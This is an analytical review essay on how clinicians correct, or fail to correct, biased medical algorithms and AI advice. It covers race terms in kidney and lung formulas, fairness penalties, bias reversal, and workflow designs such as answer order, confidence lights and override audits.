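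The researchers measured bias as the difference between a participant's accuracy for Black prisoners and for white ones. It fell from 26.6 points without AI to 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with the chart. They concluded that the chart made decisions fairer. But participants made 8 decisions in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third. With only four prisoners of each race in the first condition, even someone who treats both races alike will often get three right in one group and two in the other, which is a gap of 25 points. The researchers ignored the direction of the gap, so these chance differences do not cancel out across participants.

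Participants were right about 60% of the time in every condition. At that rate, chance alone would produce gaps close to those in the study.

| Condition | Decisions | Measured gap between races | Gap expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 points | About 27 points |
| AI advice | 16 | 16.7 points | About 19 points |
| AI advice and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | About 14 points |

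Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and concluded that the different numbers of decisions would not matter. That conclusion is hard to accept because the two columns match so closely. The gap in accuracy between male and female prisoners also fell, from 24.5 points to 11.0, although the charts were only about ethnic bias. Perhaps the charts made people more careful about fairness in general, but luck explains both declines without any change in behaviour.

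A better test of correction would be whether participants rejected more advice when the chart showed a strong bias than when it showed a weak one, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. Overall, participants agreed with the AI in 57% of cases with the chart and 59% without it, which is not a significant difference.

The study does show how hard it is to convey a bias. Participants had watched a video about the chart and could see it as they decided, but when asked, they identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and the group it disadvantaged 60% of the time. Someone who is wrong about the group will correct in the wrong direction, as Wegener and Petty's account predicts. A clinician who glances at a similar chart between patients might do no better.

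### Correcting without a warning

People can also reduce a system's disparities without knowing about them, if they have good information of their own. The best example is the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where staff often overrode wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the staff's decisions with what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the cases with the highest scores.

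| Share of cases investigated | Black children | Other children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| The tool alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

The gap was 6 points smaller with staff making the decisions than it would have been with the tool alone. The gap between poor neighbourhoods and others was also smaller. Staff using the tool investigated 58% of cases from poor neighbourhoods and 57% of the others, while the tool alone would have selected 65% and 54%.

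The staff responded to changes in the score in the same way whatever the child's race, so they were not correcting for a biased tool by discounting high scores for Black children in particular. They also relied on the calls and records, which diluted the score's influence for all children. In their earlier analysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the staff had learned to do the job before the score existed. Clinicians who have only ever worked with a system might be worse at using other information alongside it.

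A smaller gap is not necessarily a more accurate one. At any given score, staff were more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. They may have had good reasons that the score did not capture, or they may have been biased themselves. If the groups' needs differed as much as their scores did, the tool's 15-point gap would have been right and the staff would have overcompensated. The investigation figures can't rule this out. Similarly, if doctors' decisions differ less between groups than the software's recommendations do, a hospital should check outcomes before concluding that the doctors have improved on the software.

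In the hiring experiment *Michael is better than Mehmet*, people had much less information of their own. An algorithm scored job applicants, and for half of the 260 participants it scored Turkish applicants 10% lower than equally qualified Germans. Participants could change the scores, and nobody told them about the bias. About 60% of those with the biased algorithm did not notice the bias, even when the researchers asked them afterwards.

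Participants with the biased algorithm narrowed the gap, partly by raising the Turkish applicants' scores and partly by lowering the German applicants' scores. But participants with the fair algorithm made some of the same changes. With those changes subtracted, the bias led participants to narrow the gap, which was up to 10 points, by about 5 points for a management job and about 3 for a software job.

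This looks like undercorrection, but the average would be about the same if the 40% who noticed the bias had corrected it fully and everyone else had done nothing. The remedy would differ, because people who don't notice a bias need to be told about it, while people who correct too little need to know its size.

### Correcting only what seems wrong

Someone who finds a biased score plausible has no reason to correct it. Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype and questioning it when it does not. *Michael is better than Mehmet* describes a study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants were more likely to follow an algorithm's negative assessments when those assessments concerned people from an ethnic minority with a poor reputation.

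A clinician who corrects for a known bias can make bias worse even though she corrects many errors. Suppose a triage system gives too little priority to half of the patients in each of two groups, and a nurse believes that people in one group exaggerate their pain. If she corrects nearly all of the mistakes in the other group but few in the group she doubts, the hospital ends up with a disparity that the software alone did not have, even though her override rate would look acceptable.

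There is some evidence of selective adherence in the courts. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study by Albright of judges who received risk scores when deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. The judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which contributed to a wider racial gap in detention. The hotline staff could also override scores but showed no such pattern, so a hospital should check for selective adherence rather than assume it occurs.

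The hiring experiment found only weak support for it. Participants who reported warmer feelings toward Turkish people changed the algorithm's scores slightly more, but only for the management job. Negative feelings and prejudice against Turkish managers made no significant difference to the size of the changes. Only one of the six comparisons was significant, so that result could well be a coincidence. However, participants with more negative attitudes were less likely to notice the bias.

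### What is known about clinicians

None of the experiments in this section tested clinicians. Jabbour and colleagues did give hospital clinicians biased models in their 2023 study, but did not tell them about the bias, so the results show how clinicians respond to bias they have to discover themselves.

The pulse oximeter is the obvious place to look for direct evidence. This finger clip estimates the oxygen level in the blood from light that passes through the skin, and it tends to read too high in people with dark skin. In 2020 Sjoding and colleagues compared its readings with blood samples taken at almost the same time. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, which looks fairly safe, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of the samples from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

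A doctor who knows this might subtract five points from every Black patient's reading. All of these readings would then be 91% or lower. If she gives oxygen below 92%, she would treat all of these patients, although the true level was below 88% for fewer than one in eight of the readings. Some of the others may need oxygen too, but too much can do harm. If she subtracts only one point, she will miss many of the patients in danger. No fixed subtraction works well, because the device is badly wrong for a few patients and nearly right for most. When the decision matters, she can measure the oxygen directly from a blood sample instead of guessing the correction.

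The FDA warned clinicians about the problem in 2021. It advised them to treat a reading as an estimate and to look at how readings change over time instead of relying on a fixed cut-off. This is sensible advice because the device's errors vary so much between patients. But no published experiment appears to measure how far clinicians adjust a reading after such a warning, or whether the adjustment is the right size. Double correction will become a danger if manufacturers fix the sensors and doctors keep subtracting from the readings, or if doctors adjust the output of a risk model that already allows for the error.

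Undercorrection is better documented than overcompensation, though mostly among members of the public deciding about loans and job applicants. Participants in the hiring experiment closed only part of the gap, and learning about the bias changed loan decisions little or not at all. The closest evidence for overcompensation in people working with AI is an experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, which Goyal and colleagues describe. People who saw that a model used a protected characteristic, such as gender, thought it less fair and overrode it more often, even when this made the decisions less fair.

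But most of these studies could not have detected overcompensation, because they ask whether a gap between groups has narrowed, and a correction that is too large for the individual patient can still narrow it. To detect overcompensation, researchers need to know the right answer. For example, they could show two groups of clinicians patients whose true risk is 14.3%. The first group would see a score of 10% and be told that the model understates the odds by a factor of 1.5. The second would see a score of 14.3% and be told that the model had this bias but the developer has already corrected it. If both groups estimated about 14%, clinicians could handle a known bias. If the second group's estimates were nearer 20%, clinicians would be correcting the bias a second time, and hospitals would have to worry about this whenever a developer fixes a model.

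## Can a correction built into the algorithm go too far?

Developers and professional bodies also correct for differences between groups before a clinician sees the result. *Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* (Crigger, Reinbold and colleagues, 2022) warns that well-meant "race-corrected" algorithms can direct resources away from minority patients. For about two decades, US laboratories used such a correction to estimate kidney function.

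### The kidney formula

Doctors judge how well the kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), roughly the amount of blood they filter per minute. To measure it, staff infuse a chemical and track how quickly it leaves the body in urine. To avoid this work, laboratories usually estimate the rate from creatinine, a muscle waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly.

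In the studies behind the formulas, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood than other people with the same GFR. The developers attributed this to greater muscle mass, based on weak evidence, and added a race term. According to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI estimated glomerular filtration*, the term raised a Black patient's estimated GFR by 21.2% in the older of two common formulas and by 15.9% in the newer one.

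Suppose a white patient and a Black patient have the same age, sex and creatinine level. If the newer formula puts the white patient at 18, it puts the Black patient at 20.9. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant at 20 or below, so the white patient can start now and the Black patient can't until her kidneys get worse. The delay matters because the average wait for a kidney from a deceased donor was five years in 2021 (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024, *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*).

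If the Black patient's kidneys were better, the formula was treating the two patients correctly. Many hospitals decided it wasn't and used the formula's estimate for white patients for everyone. Two US kidney organisations then set up a task force, which spent ten months comparing 26 approaches. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* notes one concern, that there was no standard for deciding who counted as Black, particularly among multiracial patients. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force recommended in 2021 that all US laboratories switch to a formula refitted without race, based mainly on a study led by Inker.

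Inker and colleagues compared several formulas with measured GFR. The table gives the median errors in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size.

| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| With the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Same formula, race term dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| Refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The race term was too large, but dropping it overcompensated, replacing an overestimate with an underestimate almost twice as big. Refitting the formula split the error between the groups but couldn't bring their errors closer together, because any formula that ignores race gives the same estimate to people with the same creatinine level, age and sex. The errors are about 7.5 apart in both the second and third rows, compared with 3.2 in the first.

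The change has helped Black patients who need a transplant. From 2023 the US transplant network required hospitals to credit Black patients with the waiting time they had lost because of the race term. By March 2024 hospitals had credited more than 14,000 people with an average of two years each.

Removing race from the calculation can also create new errors. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease. Most of them presumably have estimates close to the diagnostic limit, so the harm to each is probably small, but some could miss early treatment. In a 2021 consultation described in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (Jain, Brooks and colleagues, 2023), one professional organisation warned that removing race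 could lead to Black patients being overdiagnosed and receiving dialysis or transplants too early.

Doctors use one estimate of kidney function for several decisions. An estimate that is too low gets a patient onto the transplant list sooner, but may also lead her doctor to withhold a drug or prescribe too little of it. Coots and colleagues argue that policymakers who want more Black patients to receive transplants should set that goal openly instead of relying on an inaccurate estimate. I think they are right, although it was reasonable to remove a term that overestimated these patients' kidney function.

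Laboratories can avoid much of the dilemma by also measuring cystatin C, a protein whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. Formulas that combine the two are more accurate, according to *Performance of Nuclear Magnetic Resonance-Based Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, and the task force wanted laboratories to use cystatin C more routinely.

### Lung function

Lung tests raise a similar problem. A patient blows into a machine, and software compares the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For decades, US software commonly set the expected value 10% to 15% lower for Black people, so they had to lose more lung function before a result counted as abnormal. If pollution and poverty had already damaged the lungs of the people whose results set the standard, the correction treated that damage as normal.

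In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended lung-function equations that don't include race. Diao and colleagues estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024 that the switch could change whether 12.5 million Americans count as having impaired breathing. The old and new equations were about equally good at predicting symptoms and deaths, so accuracy doesn't settle which to use. The consequences also depend on how the result is used, since a lower result can help a veteran get disability payments but keep a firefighter out of a job.

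### A race term that put more Black patients in the high-risk group

In the kidney formula, the race term made Black patients look healthier. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied a case in which a race term made Black patients look less healthy. They used data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69.1% of them Black, to predict who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years.

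A family history of the disease is a standard risk factor, but doctors record it less reliably for Black patients. In the study, 5.9% of Black participants and 8.4% of white participants reported one, although cancer was slightly more common among the Black participants. A record that shows no family history is therefore weaker evidence of low risk for a Black patient than for a white patient.

Zink and colleagues built one model without race and another in which race could change both the overall risk and the weight of family history. In the model without race, a reported family history raised everyone's predicted odds of cancer by 26%. In the other model, it raised them by 80% for white participants and only 2% for Black participants. Among people with no known family history, the predicted odds in that model were 38% higher for Black participants than for white ones.

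The model without race underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated white participants' risk. Adding race improved calibration in both groups, and Black participants' share of the riskier half rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. But the model barely improved at ranking Black participants by risk. Their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person who develops the disease above one who doesn't, rose from 0.608 to 0.611.

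Poor records probably explain only part of the result. Suppose one in ten Black participants with no known family history actually had one, and that it raised their odds by 80%. The odds for all Black participants with no known history would be 8% higher, not 38%. Those who reported a family history would still have odds about 67% higher than those who didn't, not 2%. Some reported histories may have been wrong, and Zink and colleagues also mention differences in screening, access to care and environment. The race term can improve the predictions even if no one knows exactly what it stands for, but not knowing makes it harder to tell whether it will still work at another hospital.

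### What does the difference between groups reflect?

Before correcting for a difference between groups, a developer needs to know whether it reflects a real difference in risk, a measurement error, past discrimination, or some combination of these. For example, Black men in the United States have higher rates of lung cancer than other men, which researchers attribute partly to worse access to care and greater exposure to carcinogens. This difference in risk is real even if it is unjust, and a model that left it out could deny screening to people who would benefit.

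Sometimes a model is biased because it predicts the wrong thing. Coots and colleagues describe a commercial algorithm that chose patients for extra support by predicting their medical costs. Among patients who scored just high enough to qualify, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients, because less money was spent on Black patients with the same needs. Adding race to the model would have made this worse by helping it predict Black patients' lower costs. The remedy was to predict illness instead of costs.

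The way patients enter the data can also mislead a developer. One heart failure score gives Black patients a lower risk of dying in hospital because Black patients in the data used to build it died less often. Those patients may have had better access to cardiologists than most Black patients do. If so, the score could be right at similar hospitals but dangerously low at a hospital that mainly serves poor patients.

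### Making groups equal by making predictions worse

Some developers don't add a race term but require the model to treat groups alike by some statistical measure, such as equal error rates. They can build this requirement into training:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{difference between groups}$$

The larger the number λ (lambda), the more accuracy the developer is prepared to give up to reduce the difference.

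Suppose two groups each have 100 ill and 900 healthy people, and a model uses a blood test that works better in group A than in group B. The developer could leave the test out of the model.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| With the test: ill people missed | 10 | 20 |
| With the test: healthy people flagged | 90 | 180 |
| Without the test: ill people missed | 25 | 25 |
| Without the test: healthy people flagged | 225 | 225 |

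Leaving out the test makes the error rates equal, but it harms both groups. In group B, which the developer wanted to help, the model misses five more ill people and flags 45 more healthy ones. If λ is large enough, training will still favour the model without the test.

*What makes clinical machine learning fair* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two aims that conflict here. An egalitarian developer would leave out the test to make the gap between the groups as small as possible, while a developer who follows the maximin principle would keep it to get the best result for the worst-off group. The egalitarian choice does not seem to benefit patients in group B.

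In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020), Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah tested such penalties on hospital and insurance records. They trained models for 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic, with six kinds of penalty at ten strengths. The penalties usually reduced the differences they targeted. But with few exceptions, stronger penalties for unequal error rates made the models worse for every group, and they usually made the predicted risks less well calibrated.

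One exception was predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, where a penalty that pushed the groups toward similar scores raised the AUC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. Pfohl and colleagues also acknowledge that other ways of imposing equality might reduce accuracy less. So a developer should test what a penalty does to each group instead of assuming it will help or harm.

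Training a model to perform as well as possible for the worst-off group didn't help much either. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this approach, as well as training a separate model for each group and balancing the number of patients from each group. With relatively few exceptions, these methods did no better than ordinary training on everyone's data. They conclude that improving performance for a group may require data from more patients in that group or less noisy data.

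Developers can also equalise error rates after training by giving each group its own threshold. Coots and colleagues show the effect on lung cancer screening, where the recommended threshold is a 2% risk. At 2%, the programme would miss 44% of Hispanic people with lung cancer and 10% of Black people with it. To bring both figures to about 15%, it would have to screen Hispanic people above 1.1% and Black people only above 2.3%. A Black patient with a 2.2% risk would then lose a scan she could expect to benefit from.

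*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes the more useful approach of comparing each group's net benefit before and after a hospital introduces the model. In the blood test example, this comparison would show that leaving out the blood test harms both groups.

### Bias reversal

Rambachan and Roth (2020) show mathematically, in *Bias In, Bias Out*, that a model trained on biased decisions can end up biased in the opposite direction. Their main example is police searches, but the argument also applies to medical tests.

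Suppose patients in groups A and B have identical records, which don't include how ill anyone looked. In each group, half the patients look ill to their doctors and have a 20% risk of a heart attack. The other half look well and have a 4% risk, so the average is 12% in both groups. Doctors test everyone in group A but, because of bias, only those who look ill in group B. What a model learns depends on how the developer uses these data.

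| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, using tested patients only | 12% | 20% |
| Heart attack, counting untested patients as healthy | 12% | 10% |
| Whether the doctor orders a test | 100% | 50% |

In the first row, the bias against group B makes its scores too high, because the model learns only from the group's sicker members. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. If the scores are used to decide who gets a test, they favour the group that doctors had neglected. A developer who knew about the neglect and raised group B's scores to make up for it would make them even less accurate.

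In the other two rows, the model inherits the doctors' bias, so raising the scores could help. Rambachan and Roth point out that counting untested patients as healthy is common in some medical applications. A developer therefore can't choose a correction just from knowing that doctors were biased.

Bias reversal requires that doctors act on information missing from the records and that the test results are unbiased. If the model doesn't use group membership, it may either reverse the doctors' bias or reproduce it. Rambachan and Roth also demonstrated reversal in a simulation, adding different amounts of bias to records of police searches in New York. The simulation confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how often reversal occurs in hospitals. Developers could find out by testing a random sample of the patients whom doctors would normally leave untested.

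### Language models and the patient's identity

A language model's advice can change with a patient's stated identity, even though the model has no race term to remove. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases. Each case came in 32 versions, one with no stated identity and the others with details such as race, income, housing or sexual orientation.

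The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as physicians thought necessary. But they recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

Extra care for groups that doctors have often neglected could be overcompensation, if developers trained the models to avoid this neglect. It could equally come from stereotypes in the training text, which seems more likely for the mental health assessments. To tell which, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after its developer trained it to be fair. A clinician who sees only one answer can't tell whether the patient's identity affected it, but she can resubmit the case without the identity and compare the two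 answers.

### Should clinical models use race?

The best argument for using race is that leaving it out can make patients' risk estimates wrong. Coots and colleagues built two simple models of diabetes risk from survey data on about 18,000 people. The one without race underestimated the risk for Asian people, so some of them would have missed a blood test they needed. A professional organisation told Jain's team that estimates known to be inaccurate would also mislead patients deciding about surgery.

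Critics reply that race is a social category and a poor substitute for whatever causes the difference. A race term gives every Black patient the same adjustment, regardless of wealth or ancestry, and can lead doctors to believe that the difference is biological. It may also stop researchers from looking for the cause. PREVENT, a newer set of heart risk equations, uses neighbourhood deprivation instead of race, and its developers report that it is suitably calibrated for Black patients.

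Leaving out race may also do less harm than the errors in the scores suggest. In the diabetes example, 94% of people would get the same recommendation from both models, and most of the rest are close to the threshold, where testing does little good or harm. Coots and colleagues estimate that using race would increase the overall benefit of screening by only 0.2%. They caution that this calculation is illustrative, and that using race could help much more if a missed case of the disease is more dangerous or the model's errors are further from the threshold.

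The case for a race term is therefore strongest when leaving it out would change important decisions and nobody can yet measure the cause directly. Replacing a formula can also lead to double correction. Shah says doctors often use a different cut-off when prescribing statins to East Asian patients, because an older heart risk formula overestimates their risk. They may keep that cut-off after their hospital adopts a formula without the error.

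## Which changes to the clinician's task make oversight work better?

Even a well-corrected algorithm makes mistakes, so hospitals also need clinicians to get better at catching them. A hospital can change when the clinician sees the AI's output, how the software words and explains it, and how much of it one person has to check. Two popular changes have already had disappointing results. Heatmaps did not help clinicians recognise biased models, and answering before seeing the AI's output did not protect Schlicker's participants from a failing model.

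### Who goes first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians who saw an AI's analysis before giving their own with physicians who answered first. Seventy US physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to behave like a colleague. Those who answered first pasted their answers into the system and could revise them after reading its opinion. In both workflows, the software could also produce a synthesis that listed agreements and disagreements and criticised each diagnosis. The researchers wanted physicians to think about the disagreements instead of simply accepting or ignoring a recommendation.

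Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those in the second group had scored 75% before they saw the AI's opinion. A second look at the case would have helped a little even without an AI, so it may explain some of their improvement. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first.

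Cases also took longer when physicians answered first, averaging 688 seconds compared with 631 when the AI went first. The 688-second average rose to 723 after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. For a doctor with 20 patients a day, the larger difference adds up to about half an hour. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists gave the AI's estimates more weight when hurried, so a safeguard that takes time could lose some of its benefit by making doctors more hurried.

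The trial doesn't show which order protects better against wrong advice, because the researchers planted no errors. But among physicians who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they read the AI's opinion, and rose in 36%. *AI Consilium* (2026) also warns that a plausible second opinion can move a physician in the wrong direction.

The AI also anchored on the physicians' diagnoses. In a sample of cases where it went second, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where it went first, even though the researchers had told it to disregard the physician's answer. If the AI agrees with a physician because it has read her answer, its agreement is weak evidence that she is right. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examined the same problem in newer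 models, including GPT-5, and counted how often they repeated a clinician's harmful suggestion.

One remedy would be to run the AI on the case before it receives the physician's answer, but show her the result only after she has answered. Neither first answer could then anchor the other. Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement, although it would require only a small change to the software.

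### A warning light for doubtful advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tried to direct physicians' attention to the advice most likely to be wrong. A nudge changes how a choice looks but leaves people free to choose. The same group had run the earlier trial of planted errors among physicians in Pakistan. In the new study, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors.

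Half of the physicians saw two additional cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to give them realistic expectations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists accurate expectations as a possible remedy for automation bias. The second cue was a coloured light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models from different companies rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three were 100% confident, and orange otherwise.

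Physicians with the cues scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher across all six cases (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues made no difference when the advice was right, the gain on the three flawed cases was about 15 points. Every physician in the nudge group saw both cues, so the trial can't show whether the test scores contributed anything.

The lights probably worked better in this study than they would in a hospital. The researchers had written the errors into the recommendations, so the three models were checking mistakes that none of them had made. If ChatGPT itself misdiagnoses a patient, another copy of the same model may well agree with the diagnosis, and models from other companies may miss the same error. The light could then be green for the errors a physician most needs to catch.

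### How the AI explains itself

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form of an explanation affects accuracy. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with CT or MRI images. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought). The researchers left the model's errors in place.

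| Advice | AI's diagnosis correct | Radiologists followed it when correct | Radiologists followed it when wrong | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was itself correct. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

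Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify the model's errors. It did so compared with the list, but not compared with a diagnosis alone, since radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often with the reasoning and with no explanation. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making them more likely to accept correct advice. The model was also more accurate in this format, because asking GPT-4 to reason changed some of its answers. When the researchers compared only cases in which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared, though it remained in a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness.

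The list of five diagnoses did badly even though doctors often think in such lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make people less likely to consider a sixth. That can't be the whole explanation, because in 3 of the 7 cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list, and many radiologists still chose the first. The figures for wrong advice come from different cases, seven for the list and four for the reasoning, so some of the gap may reflect how tempting those particular errors were.

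Both kinds of explanation were roughly 200 words long, compared with 63 for the diagnosis alone. With either kind, a radiologist who reads 60 scans a day would have about 8,000 more words to read.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tested also showing physicians how a model had used its tools. They misjudged its answers less often than those of a model that showed only its reasoning. But they still trusted a wrong answer in 49 cases (23.9%) and distrusted a correct one in only 5 (4.6%). Seeing a model's work seems to make people more willing to accept its answer, which helps only when the answer is right.

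### Recommending an action or describing a risk

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) changed only the wording of the advice. The researchers showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a mental health crisis line. For each, participants chose whether to send medical help, or the police if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

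Some participants received advice from a language model that the researchers had trained to recommend police help more often for African-American and Muslim men. One version of the model recommended either police or medical help, while the other either flagged a call for risk of violence or showed no flag.

Clinicians showed no bias without AI. When they saw the biased recommendations, their odds of calling the police were 54% higher for African-American men than for Caucasian men, and 49% higher for Muslim men than for others. Neither difference was significant with the biased flags. Non-experts showed the same pattern.

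The flags worked because clinicians largely ignored them. A biased recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.82, whereas a biased flag had no detectable effect. But an unbiased model's flags also seemed to have less influence than its recommendations, multiplying the odds by 1.57 instead of 2.74, though this difference could be due to chance. If a clinician would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases, an unbiased recommendation would raise this to 54% and an unbiased flag to 40%.

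The experiment had no right answers, so it can't show whether anyone made better decisions. The change of wording also removed information, because the recommending model always gave a recommendation, while the flagging model showed nothing when it detected no risk. The summaries stated race and religion openly, which may have made participants more cautious.

A flag lets the clinician decide what the risk justifies, which fits the argument that a manufacturer shouldn't make that value judgment for her. But *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI advice, points out that descriptive systems also involve values, and someone still has to choose the threshold for a flag.

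### Giving the AI and the clinician separate jobs

The remedies so far leave one person to check everything. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol to divide the work instead. They offer three models:

- The AI does the first part of the job, such as summarising the patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
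- The radiologist interprets the scan, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and they share the rest.

One argument for dividing cases between AI and clinicians is that radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk in which Rajpurkar described an experiment with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed most of them, but its help did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave its output too little weight. Help was most useful when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident. He therefore proposed letting the AI read the cases it is confident about, giving clinicians the rest, and showing them its advice only when they are unsure.

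Letting the AI handle some cases alone would remove automation bias and algorithm aversion from those cases, but only because no clinician would review them. Suppose that in the screening example the AI clears the 6,000 people with the lowest scores, and 3 of the 100 ill people are among them. Radiologists then read 4,000 scans instead of 10,000, so they can give each one more attention, and the share of scans from ill people rises from 1% to 2.4%. But no clinician can catch the other 3 cases unless some cleared scans are also checked, and a random check of 600 would have only a 27% chance of including any of them.

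Confidence is also a poor safeguard against the AI's confident errors, which matter most here. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes and published results before hospitals adopt their models widely. Rajpurkar co-founded a company that develops radiology AI, according to Radiology Today, so he has a commercial interest in how hospitals use it.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that comes close to testing the first model. The chatbot prepared patients' information before they saw a specialist. Researchers looked for signs that specialists were copying its assessments, but could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had its report from the notes of those who didn't. This is somewhat reassuring about deference, but it may also mean that the report had little influence on the doctors' decisions. In either case, the chatbot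 could still occasionally leave out a symptom that the specialist never asks about.

### A second reader

A hospital can also keep the radiologist's full reading and add an independent second reading by the AI, as the GEMINI study did. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* explains that this could work because the errors of people and software overlap only partly. People tend to miss things because they are tired or distracted, while software tends to fail on unfamiliar kinds of images.

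The drawback is that someone has to settle the disagreements. In the earlier example, a radiologist and an AI with independent errors together missed only 2 of 100 ill people. If the radiologist's specificity is 95%, they would disagree about 1,412 of the 10,000 screening scans, of which only 26 belong to ill people. At ten minutes each, an arbiter would need 235 hours to review them. An arbiter who knows that the AI raised most of the flags and that nearly all of them are false may start dismissing them quickly, and alert fatigue would then return at the arbitration step.

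*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review of 21 studies, found that AI performed most consistently as a supervised second reader or as a tool for sorting cases. But 18 of the studies were retrospective, only one was a randomised trial, and none measured what happened to patients.

### Checking the checkers

Many systems can record each time a clinician overrides the AI. Such a log takes little effort to keep, but the override rate alone is weak evidence of whether the clinician is overriding the right outputs. Suppose two doctors each review 1,000 AI outputs, 100 of them wrong. If one overrides only the 100 wrong outputs and the other overrides 100 correct ones, both have an override rate of 10%.

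| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs she overrides | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Correct outputs she overrides | 20 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong outputs she accepts | 20 | 90 |

Doctor B's overrides are no better than random, but the log would show the same override rate for both doctors. To tell them apart, the hospital needs to check whether the doctor's decision was correct in a sample of cases, including cases where the doctor accepted the output. Among 100 accepted outputs, a reviewer would expect to find about 2 errors for doctor A and 10 for doctor B. The reviewer should judge each case without seeing the AI's answer, since otherwise she may defer to it too.

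*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) shows why hospitals need to know both how often physicians accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. In the study, 46 physicians answered questions without AI and then with it, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. They therefore rejected about a third of the correct advice and accepted about a third of the wrong advice in these cases.

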